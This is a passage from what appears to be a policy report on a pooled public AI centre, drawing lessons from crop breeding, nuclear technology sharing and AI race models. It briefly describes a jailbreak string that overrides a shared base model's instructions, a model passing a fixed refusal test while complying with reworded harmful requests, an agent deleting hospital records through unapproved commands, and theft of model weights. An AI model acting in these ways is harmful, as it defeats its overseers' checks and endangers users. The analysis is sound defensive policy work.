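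CGIAR distributed the same species in Latin America. CIAT, its centre in Colombia, selected a line from Nigerian seed, and national agencies began releasing it in 1980. It grew well on poor, acid soils and gave ranchers more feed. It has also invaded nature reserves in the Brazilian savanna.

Researchers could have foreseen this, because they selected plants that established quickly, produced a lot of seed and survived drought, fire and grazing, and those qualities make a plant likely to become a weed. In 1994 the ecologist Mark Lonsdale followed up more than 460 pasture species that scientists had brought to northern Australia between 1947 and 1985. Only 21 had proved useful, 60 had become weeds, and only four were useful without also being weeds. Lonsdale's count is better evidence of how often such releases go wrong than the other cases are, because he started with every introduction rather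 than with the failures. But it covers only pasture plants in one region, and most food crops cannot survive for long without a farmer.

### The centres' repair work

| Case | Early warning | Who noticed the harm | Time to correction | Could people undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planthoppers | Damage on IRRI's farm in 1964 | Entomologists, and farmers who reached the president | 22 years to Indonesia's ban, then a relapse | They could replace the rice, but the insects stayed adapted |
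| Groundwater | Swaminathan's speech in 1968 | Well monitors, then satellite researchers | No correction after 58 years | Farmers could switch crops; aquifers refill slowly |
| Maize blight | Philippine reports in the early 1960s | Farmers and plant pathologists | About two years | Yes |
| Gamba grass | Weedy traits, visible from the start | Ecologists and land managers | A weed declaration after more than 70 years | Only in small patches |

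Defenders of the centres can reply that the centres did much to correct their own mistakes. IRRI searched traditional varieties for resistance to planthoppers and found the first source in 1967. Its most durable success, IR64, had 20 traditional varieties from eight countries among its ancestors. CGIAR's genebanks exist partly because of fears about uniformity, which the maize blight made more urgent. Rice Today's *The 2nd Green Revolution* reports that rice farmers' insecticide use in the Philippines fell slightly below its level before the Green Revolution. It attributes this partly to education campaigns based on research by IRRI and others, and partly to high insecticide prices.

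This is a good reply to the charge that the centres ignored the damage. A permanent public institute can keep working on a problem for decades after a company would have lost interest. But IRRI's first remedy, resistant seed, mostly failed while governments kept subsidising spraying. Indonesia issued its decree after scientists from FAO and an Indonesian university persuaded the president, and the recovery began to reverse when money and political support ran out. An AI centre would also need partners with authority over how people use its models.

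### How similar failures could happen with AI

Suppose a pooled centre publishes a language model, and hundreds of organisations build on it. A bank uses it to answer customers, a clinic to summarise patients' notes and a school to help with homework. Like the maize hybrids, these products look different but share a common base. Then someone finds a string of text that makes the underlying model ignore its instructions. Attackers can practise on a downloaded copy and try the same text on every product. Some companies will have retrained the model or added filters that stop the attack, but one discovery could still expose many organisations at once.

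A public model could reduce this danger by adding variety if those organisations would otherwise all have used the same private model. The risk grows if the free model drives out several competitors. The centre could also share one fix with everybody, as IRRI tried to do with resistant seed. But IRRI's seedling test is a warning, because a model that learns to refuse a fixed list of harmful requests can do well on the centre's test and still comply with a harmful request that is worded differently.

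Harm can also come from what users combine with a model. A centre might publish a reliable model for writing code, and a software company might sell it with a program that lets the model run commands on a customer's servers without approval. One wrong command could then delete a hospital's records. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this risk, much as yield trials did not reveal the effect of cheap electricity on groundwater. The comparison with crops is close because a model's effects depend heavily on the access people give it. The centre could test its model with common tools and publish advice, but it could not control what other companies sold.

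Slow feedback is a less certain parallel. Suppose a health ministry installs a public model on computers in rural clinics, and the model sometimes gives the wrong dose when used in a local language. A nurse who notices tells a supervisor, who may not want to embarrass the ministry that chose the system. The centre receives no record of the model's answers because the model runs on the clinic's computer. On the other hand, software users often publish obvious faults within hours, and a researcher can repeat a test in minutes instead of waiting for the next harvest. Gradual harms, such as nurses losing the ability to check doses themselves, would be harder to notice. Training users to test the product where they work, as the field schools did, could be a partial remedy.

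Researchers can be slow to respond even when information is available. In a chapter of *Science in the System* (2024), Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades describe how CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, bred maize with better protein to fill a supposed worldwide protein gap. By 1975 most nutritionists had concluded that people mainly lacked calories, but CIMMYT continued the work until the 1990s, with generous UN funding for much of that time. An AI centre with a grant for a particular model could find it equally hard to stop work on it.

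The centre could not recall weights it had published. If it found that version one of a model gave dangerous chemical advice, it could publish a safer version two, and most companies would switch because they wanted a product that worked. American farmers gave up their vulnerable maize for the same reason. But copies of version one would remain, as gamba grass does in places where nobody wants it. Unlike the grass, a model normally needs a person to copy it, but the people most likely to keep and share version one are those who want the dangerous advice.

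### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Nearly all the harm in these four cases was accidental. Pesticide sellers and politicians sometimes had reasons to ignore it, but farmers wanted a good harvest and would have avoided the damage if they could. Planthoppers and fungi adapted to new crops, a little like human attackers, but only through chance mutation and survival. A person who wants to cause harm can compare several AI models, choose the most useful one and plan around its safeguards. People have already misused openly released models on purpose.

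The Green Revolution offers one example of intentional harm. Many people in rural Asia have killed themselves with pesticides, and Sri Lanka greatly reduced its suicide rate by banning the most poisonous ones. The bans worked because pesticides run out and people have to buy more, whereas a ban on a published AI model would not remove the copies people already had.

Deliberate misuse also weakens the best safeguard in the crop cases, which was that people eventually noticed the damage and told others. Farmers had every reason to report dying rice, but someone using a model to plan an attack will hide it. Public warnings are also riskier for AI. Breeders could have discussed the Philippine reports about Texas cytoplasm openly without helping the fungus. If an AI centre announces a dangerous flaw in a model it has already released, it helps honest users protect themselves, but it also tells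 attackers which old copies to look for.

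## Evidence from shared nuclear research and industry

Since the 1950s, governments have shared civilian nuclear technology, knowing that some recipients might use it to make bombs. The United States offered reactors and training abroad under its Atoms for Peace programme. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspect nuclear sites for signs of military use. Political scientists have since tried to measure whether this assistance spread nuclear weapons.

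A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of atoms that split most easily. Most power stations need uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs need about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor, which many people had thought harmless, raised the risk.

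Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own research covers a narrower set of transfers: bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If those transfers account for most of the spread of nuclear weapons, a supplier could keep training scientists at much lower risk than Fuhrmann's results suggest.

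Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, which is closer to what a pooled centre would provide. For each country and year from 1972 to 2000, they counted IAEA projects on finding uranium, making fuel, and designing or running reactors. For an otherwise typical country, going from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised the predicted chance of having a weapons programme that year from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent, a fivefold increase in a very small risk. For a country like Iran in 2000, a similar change added 12 percentage points. Once Brown and Kaplow allowed for IAEA projects, the agreements that Fuhrmann had counted no longer had a clear effect.

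The IAEA spent about $6.6 million on these riskier projects in 2010, less than 6 per cent of its project spending. It spent far more on nuclear safety, medicine and farming. The agency could have dropped the riskier projects and kept most of its work. An AI centre might be able to do the same if its dangerous work were as easy to separate from the rest.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring. Miller counted 28 countries that had built, inherited or begun building nuclear power stations by 2009 and had never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had started building a power station first. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction were more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons programme in a given year (0.51 against 0.20 per cent), but they were also richer and more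 industrialised.

Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences, and none showed a significant effect of nuclear power. In one that adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher in countries with nuclear power and about seven times as high in countries with an industrial base. The results make a large effect of nuclear power unlikely, but Miller acknowledges that the tests could miss a moderate one because weapons programmes are so rare.

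### Help that a supplier can withdraw

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements, including those for research and training. Miller counted only power stations. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement about nuclear power but never began to build a power station.

Power stations also restrain governments in ways that training courses do not. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit them, which makes a secret weapons programme nearby harder to hide. Most stations depend on imported fuel, so a government caught building a bomb could lose part of its electricity supply. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

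Governments that wanted to avoid attention could pursue nuclear weapons without building power stations. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and thought the country would need a large foreign-supplied reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s.

Suppliers could also bargain by threatening to withhold supplies. After India used material from a civilian reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* that these conditional offers persuaded governments to join such agreements, most importantly the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

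API access to an AI model is a little like imported nuclear fuel, because the centre can cut a user off, while published weights are more like nuclear training, which cannot be taken back. A pooled AI centre could therefore ask governments for safety commitments in return for API access, but it would lose that leverage over any model whose weights it had published.

### Governments that already want a bomb

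All these studies face a selection problem. Suppose five governments out of a hundred already want a bomb and ask for training in reactor physics, while most of the others ask for help treating cancer. A researcher would later find more weapons programmes among the countries that received reactor training, even if the training had made no difference.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found little evidence that worries about proliferation determined who received civilian nuclear technology. Strategic interests better explained who received it. A supplier may help a friendly country because that country has a dangerous neighbour, which may also be why the country wants a bomb.

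Brown and Kaplow tried to separate cause from selection by looking at timing. Countries with more of the riskier projects were more likely to start a weapons programme a year later. The link was still visible after three years, but it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. This is some evidence that the help encouraged weapons programmes. But a government can want a bomb for years before historians can date the start of its programme, so timing cannot rule out selection.

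Scott Sagan wrote in his 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, that robust knowledge about the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons was still lacking. The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also uncertain. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

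The selection problem offers little reassurance about a pooled AI centre. If selection explains most of the pattern, some of the most dangerous applicants will be among the keenest to join, and the centre will have to tell them apart from the rest.

### How the IAEA screened requests

The IAEA's record suggests that an organisation created to share technology will be bad at screening projects for risk. IAEA staff choose which projects to propose, and a board of 35 countries approves almost all of them by consensus. Until 2005, the department responsible for inspections reviewed projects only after they had been approved, according to former officials whom Brown and Kaplow interviewed. One retired official recalled marking several projects as risky and finding colleagues "stunned because no one had ever flagged anything before".

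Board members had little information about the projects either. They received the list a few weeks before the vote. American auditors reviewed 1,565 projects that the US government had flagged as possible proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, and found that only 3 per cent came with more than a title.

The IAEA's staff had reasons not to examine requests for help too closely. Their job was to promote nuclear technology, and most member countries received help and wanted more. The agency did stop helping with enrichment and plutonium extraction in 1977, which shows that such an organisation can rule out a whole category of work after an alarming event. It found judging individual requests much harder. An AI centre would do better to have requests judged by people outside the department that distributes its models, and to let them refuse a request before anyone approves it.

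### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

The best-known nuclear theft from a multinational project involved uranium enrichment. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to work together on enrichment using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two main kinds of uranium. Their joint company became Urenco. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

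Khan had only a limited security clearance, but he knew German and Dutch, and in 1974 he helped translate secret German centrifuge designs. That year, after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts.

A colleague, Frits Veerman, warned his superiors about Khan, and the firm moved Khan to other work before he left. Ruud Lubbers, who had been Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that American intelligence had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

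Pakistan had begun its weapons programme in 1972, before the theft. Even after the theft, its engineers had to buy special metals and precision parts, build a plant and learn to run thousands of fragile machines. Pakistan could probably build a weapon by the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan's return. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that a country with fairly modest technical skills could develop centrifuges by itself, which suggests that Pakistan might eventually have managed without Khan and that he mainly saved it time.

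From the late 1980s Khan and his associates also saved other countries time by selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which soon gave up its weapons programme without having built a working enrichment plant.

Pooling made the theft easier in one respect. The partners were combining their work, so German designs went to a Dutch contractor and their secrecy depended on that firm's security. A national project can also have a careless contractor, but a multinational one has more contractors to watch and more authorities, each of which may assume another has done the checking.

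### Why CERN can publish its results

CERN's founding governments avoided this problem by choosing particle accelerators over a reactor, which some early supporters of a joint European laboratory had considered. Accelerators had less military and commercial value. Under its 1953 convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available.

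CERN's choice of subject also makes vetting less important. The laboratory worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, and India and Pakistan are both associate members today. A visiting physicist who wants to help build a bomb at home will find little of use in CERN's results, so CERN does not need to know everyone's loyalties to publish safely. Urenco did hold useful secrets, and only its checks kept them from someone with the wrong loyalties.

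A copied centrifuge design is much more useful to someone seeking a bomb than a copied CERN paper. The design shows how to build a machine that can make material for a bomb. The CERN paper explains something about particles, and repeating its experiment would require an enormous machine and still not produce a weapon.

CERN's record is weak evidence about whether publishing dangerous research is safe, because CERN decided at the start not to do any. An AI centre that designed tests or studied small models could be nearly as open as CERN. If the centre trained frontier models, its results could be dangerous even if its purpose were peaceful. It would then be more like the uranium enrichment company Urenco, even if it were called a "CERN for AI", as in many proposals.

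### Stolen designs and stolen weights

A centrifuge design tells its holder how to build something. Model weights are the main part of the finished product.

| | Centrifuge designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief still needs | Uranium, special metals, precision parts and a plant | Enough computers, and software to run the model |
| Time before use | About a decade in Pakistan | Possibly days |
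| What outsiders might notice | Purchases, shipments and buildings | Very little |
| How others get it | Parts and experts usually have to travel | Someone sends another copy |
| How long it stays valuable | Decades | Until other available models catch up |

Several of the restraints on nuclear proliferation would not apply to stolen model weights. Governments could stop a ship on its way to Libya, but weights can be sent over the internet. The computers needed to run a model are also easier to get than uranium, because many companies rent them out. The largest models need expensive hardware to run well, but far less of it than their developers needed to train them.

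The last row is the most reassuring. Iran was still using centrifuges based on a 1970s design decades later, whereas a stolen model adds less risk as developers release better ones.

The harm from stolen weights also depends on the thief's aim. A model can carry out much of a computer attack itself, so for that purpose the weights are close to a working weapon. Someone who wants to spread a disease would still need a laboratory, materials and some practical skill. For that person the model is more like Khan's documents, with the important difference that it can also answer questions.

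### Guarding the weights

In 2024 the American research institute RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should keep out. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth most operations by the most capable states, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. RAND advised companies to keep few copies of their weights, limit and monitor access, watch for threats from their own staff and hire outsiders to test their defences. It thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and getting there would take several years and help from governments.

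Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met even the third security level. The two security tiers that Juijn and colleagues propose for a European centre correspond roughly to the second and fourth levels, so their upper tier would have been well beyond what companies were doing at the time.

Companies' security has improved since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the model's weights, designed to stop most criminals and other groups without a state's resources. But its policy did not require protection against states that singled the company out, or against trusted staff with continuing access to the systems that handle the weights. An insider with that access who worked for a government would pose a threat similar to Khan's.

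Insiders are a real danger. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He took documents rather than model weights, but he took them from one of the world's richest technology companies. A pooled public centre would need better security with less money, probably while paying public-sector salaries.

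### Would a multinational staff help?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a multinational staff can weaken vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and he passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, also spied for the Soviets, so employing only Americans would not have kept the secret.

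According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this espionage that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build such a system and count on secrecy to give them time to finish it.

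A pooled AI centre would give more governments a chance to recruit or threaten someone on its staff, especially if employees had families at home. It would also give some governments less reason to steal from it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands did not have to steal centrifuge designs from Urenco because they shared the company, while Pakistan, which had no share, obtained them through theft. Broad membership would therefore leave fewer governments likely to steal, but those governments would have more employees to approach.

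A multinational staff could also protect the model weights. The centre could require people from at least two countries to approve any transfer, so that no government could take a copy through its own citizens alone. This would be especially useful against the host government, which controls the building and the local police. It would work only if all members accepted the same vetting, and if the centre took employees' reports about colleagues more seriously than Veerman's employer took his.

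Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. A study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety found that sharing the more complex technologies takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. Members of an AI centre might likewise exchange a simple safety test but refuse to show one another how they protect their best models.

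### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Many researchers think that writing about AI relies too much on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history, along with the published objections. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI research, and AI changes quickly. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about how dangerous the bomb was.

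Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even between very different technologies. If inspections worked for reactors because inspectors could see and count them, inspecting AI models may be harder, because inspectors could not count copies of a model in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of using nuclear history as a warning, but it gives little support for copying an institution such as the IAEA and expecting it to work as before.

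The comparison is strongest for the computers that train frontier models. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Governments might therefore find it easier to control chips than nuclear equipment. Belfield admits this would change if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power.

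Controlling chips would do much less to contain a model that already exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about released weights, which Hatz notes have no direct nuclear parallel. The point applies equally to stolen weights, so even the Khan case probably understates how fast a dangerous capability could spread from an AI centre.

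## Theoretical arguments about races, release and pooled research

Urenco lost its centrifuge designs through a single Dutch contractor, however well the British and German partners guarded theirs. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good, because everybody gets only as much of it as the least careful member provides. Scientific discovery is usually a best-shot public good. If five laboratories look for a way to detect deception by AI models and one finds and publishes it, everyone has the method even if the other four fail.

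A pooled AI network would have to supply both discovery and containment. For example, a network might have five centres, each scored out of ten for research and security. If the research scores are 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the network can make the discoveries of its best centre. If the security scores are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, and every centre holds the same secret model, the network is only as secure as its worst centre. A donor who wants discoveries should therefore fund the best research group, while one who wants containment should fund the worst-guarded centre, even though few donors would be keen to reward it.

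People also have different reasons to contribute to the two goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, start from the theory that free riding, or leaving others to contribute, should be worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. Someone who does nothing can still use another person's discovery, but a family that neglects its stretch of wall floods its own house. Their experiments strongly confirmed the theory. This is a good argument for pooling research money, because each government might otherwise wait for another to pay. The theory is less reassuring about containment, because it assumes that every member wants to prevent the spread of dangerous models. If one government did not fear a particular model, or hoped it would spread, that government's security would set the level for everyone.

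Safety research has features of both. One good team can invent a method, but a single developer that ignores it can still cause an accident. Developers are more likely to ignore it when they fear losing a race.

### A race in symbols and numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, which many later models extend. *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

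A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But the wins it would have had anyway are now riskier, so it also loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

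The table applies this formula with µ = 1 to a race between five teams. In one case, three of them merge into a pooled centre. In the other, governments set up the centre as an extra competitor.

| Situation | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate teams | 80% | 60% |
| Three teams merge, leaving three | 67% | 33% |
| The centre enters as a sixth team | 83% | 67% |

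Nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. With µ at 5, the danger falls to zero in every cell of the table except the one for six teams with *e* = 1, where it is 17 per cent. The direction of the change is more informative. A centre that replaces competitors makes the race safer, and one that joins them makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also think joint projects could reduce enmity. A merger that did this would cut the danger for the five teams from 80 per cent to 33 per cent.

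Later work mostly supports the point about the number of competitors. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But the simple model treats the merged team as an ordinary team. It leaves out the possibility that three merged laboratories would be far ahead of the rest, or that disagreements over where to put the computers would delay them for years.

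It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two rival states. When the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. This counts against a public centre that never catches up with the leading companies but keeps training powerful models in the attempt.

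Even if a public centre were more careful than the companies, as supporters might argue, that alone would not reliably improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. A centre meant to restore national competitiveness might be only a little more careful than the companies.

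### When seeing a rival's work helps

Members of a pooled centre would learn how far the others had got. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge often leads teams to take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses 90 per cent safety, while a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses only 10 per cent.

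For five teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give a 60 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 72 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. Real developers know something about their own capability, so the last two figures matter most, and between those two cases openness lowers the risk a little. With greater enmity or a larger µ, secrecy can be safer.

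Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the stronger state does not always win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In their simulation of two hostile states, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above 6, and safer when it was below. Above 6, two states that discover they are evenly matched both cut safety sharply. Below 6, luck matters more, so cutting safety gains them little, and public knowledge also stops a weak state from gambling in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

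The missile race of the 1950s is their example of the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and rushed to build their own. By 1961 they had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviet government had shown its real numbers, the Americans might have hurried less. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 is the counterexample, because a public success by a close rival made the United States speed up.

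In both of these models, developers choose their precautions once. If they can watch each other and respond, information also lets them catch a rival breaking a promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

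If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back, and the firm in front stops at some point to wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A forum where rivals could agree to slow down would be most useful at these intermediate levels. Several heads of leading American AI companies publicly supported pacing in September 2026, but a firm can support it sincerely and still race if it expects the others to.

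Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing, which means staying level with safety, would then give them 5 per cent growth without the risk of disaster. If that risk is constant over time, both firms do better by pacing together when racing would bring a yearly chance of disaster above about 5 per cent. If a pooled centre raised the speed of safety research to 80 per cent of the firms' top speed, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. But each firm would still prefer to pull ahead alone, and Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can therefore persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

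Secrecy makes pacing harder in their model because a firm that can hide its best system until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when risk is high relative to profit, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up.

The two groups of models differ because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing whether others are keeping an agreement helps rivals, but knowing that they are only slightly behind can tempt them to race. A pooled centre might therefore verify how much computing power each member uses for training without publishing a ranking of their unreleased models. This would only partly hide the ranking, since a member's computing power is some indication of its rank.

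These arguments apply only to rivals that join the centre. A centre limited to like-minded allies would let them see one another's work but leave out their main competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster still cuts its precautions when its rival cares less, so even a group of careful governments would be under pressure to cut theirs.

### Sharing safety methods

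Free safety research may not make AI safer if developers respond to it by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a theoretical model by Robert Trager and others. Suppose a centre publishes a technique that halves the chance of a serious failure in an AI model of a given capability. A company could release the same AI model at half the risk. It could also give the AI model more power over customers' systems, or skip some tests and release it earlier, until the risk is back where it started. Drivers may also take more risks when they wear seat belts, but usually only enough to lose part of the benefit, whereas competition between AI companies could cancel all the benefit of the research.

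The effect of a safety improvement depends on how companies already behave. Somewhat careful companies have held back some performance for safety, and a small improvement lets them use that performance. Reckless companies already run at the highest performance they can manage, so a small improvement makes them safer. Large improvements help in both cases. In rare versions of the model, a safety breakthrough increases the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. There are still good reasons to fund safety research, but the argument weakens the hope that research can replace limits on what companies may release.

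### Sharing in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse a bargain in which a state that is behind in a technology race agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Cash might not work, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the lagging state close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

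When the prize for technological leadership is large, the two states can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A state that is nearly level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has no need to offer anything. AI developers can move in and out of this range quickly, so a centre that took ten years to negotiate could easily miss it.

If an AI centre gave its results to everyone, as CGIAR does, it could not offer states access in return for accepting limits, because it would have nothing left to withhold. An AI network could instead publish its safety tests freely and reserve access to powerful but less dangerous systems for states that accept limits.

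Free release could also bring weaker states back into a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of when states use technology before learning to make it safe, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, that state often leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Published frontier weights would help it catch up. But states that stay behind may feel desperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people took less care when they were losing.

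Sharing the gains from AI may be safer than sharing the technology. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a pause by both sides is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If a pooled centre promised non-members part of the income or medical benefits from its AI, and they believed the promise, it could reduce that advantage without giving anyone the weights.

### Ten centres and one dangerous model

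Well-meaning organisations might release something they should not even when they are not in a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one member is optimistic enough to take it, even if all the others hold back. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Their examples include the magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism already, and each had kept it secret.

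If each of *N* members independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, ten AI centres in a network might all hold a dangerous model, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes would be about 40 per cent. With 15 centres, the number in CGIAR, it would be about 54 per cent.

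A shared veto, under which all ten centres must approve a release, almost removes this danger if their errors are independent. But it also lets one overly cautious centre block a useful model. In the table, each centre is also assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a useful release.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a useful model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
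| Any centre may publish | 40% | Almost zero |
| Two centres must agree | 9% | Almost zero |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| Nine of the ten must agree | Almost zero | 9% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 40% |

Suppose the network considers 100 models, of which 95 are useful and five are dangerous. If any centre may publish, about two dangerous models get out. If every centre has a veto, no dangerous models get out, but the network blocks about 38 useful ones. The veto is better than letting any centre publish only if one dangerous release does more harm than 19 useful releases do good. That is plausible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but clearly false for one that does only minor harm, such as occasionally giving bad gardening advice.

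A simple majority looks far better than either extreme, and Bostrom and colleagues also find that voting does well. But the tiny percentages in the table are correct only if the centres make their mistakes independently. If all ten use the same safety test, and it misses 3 per cent of dangerous models, about 3 per cent will be released even if release requires a unanimous vote. The centres should therefore test models in different ways, although sharing methods is one of the reasons for having a network.

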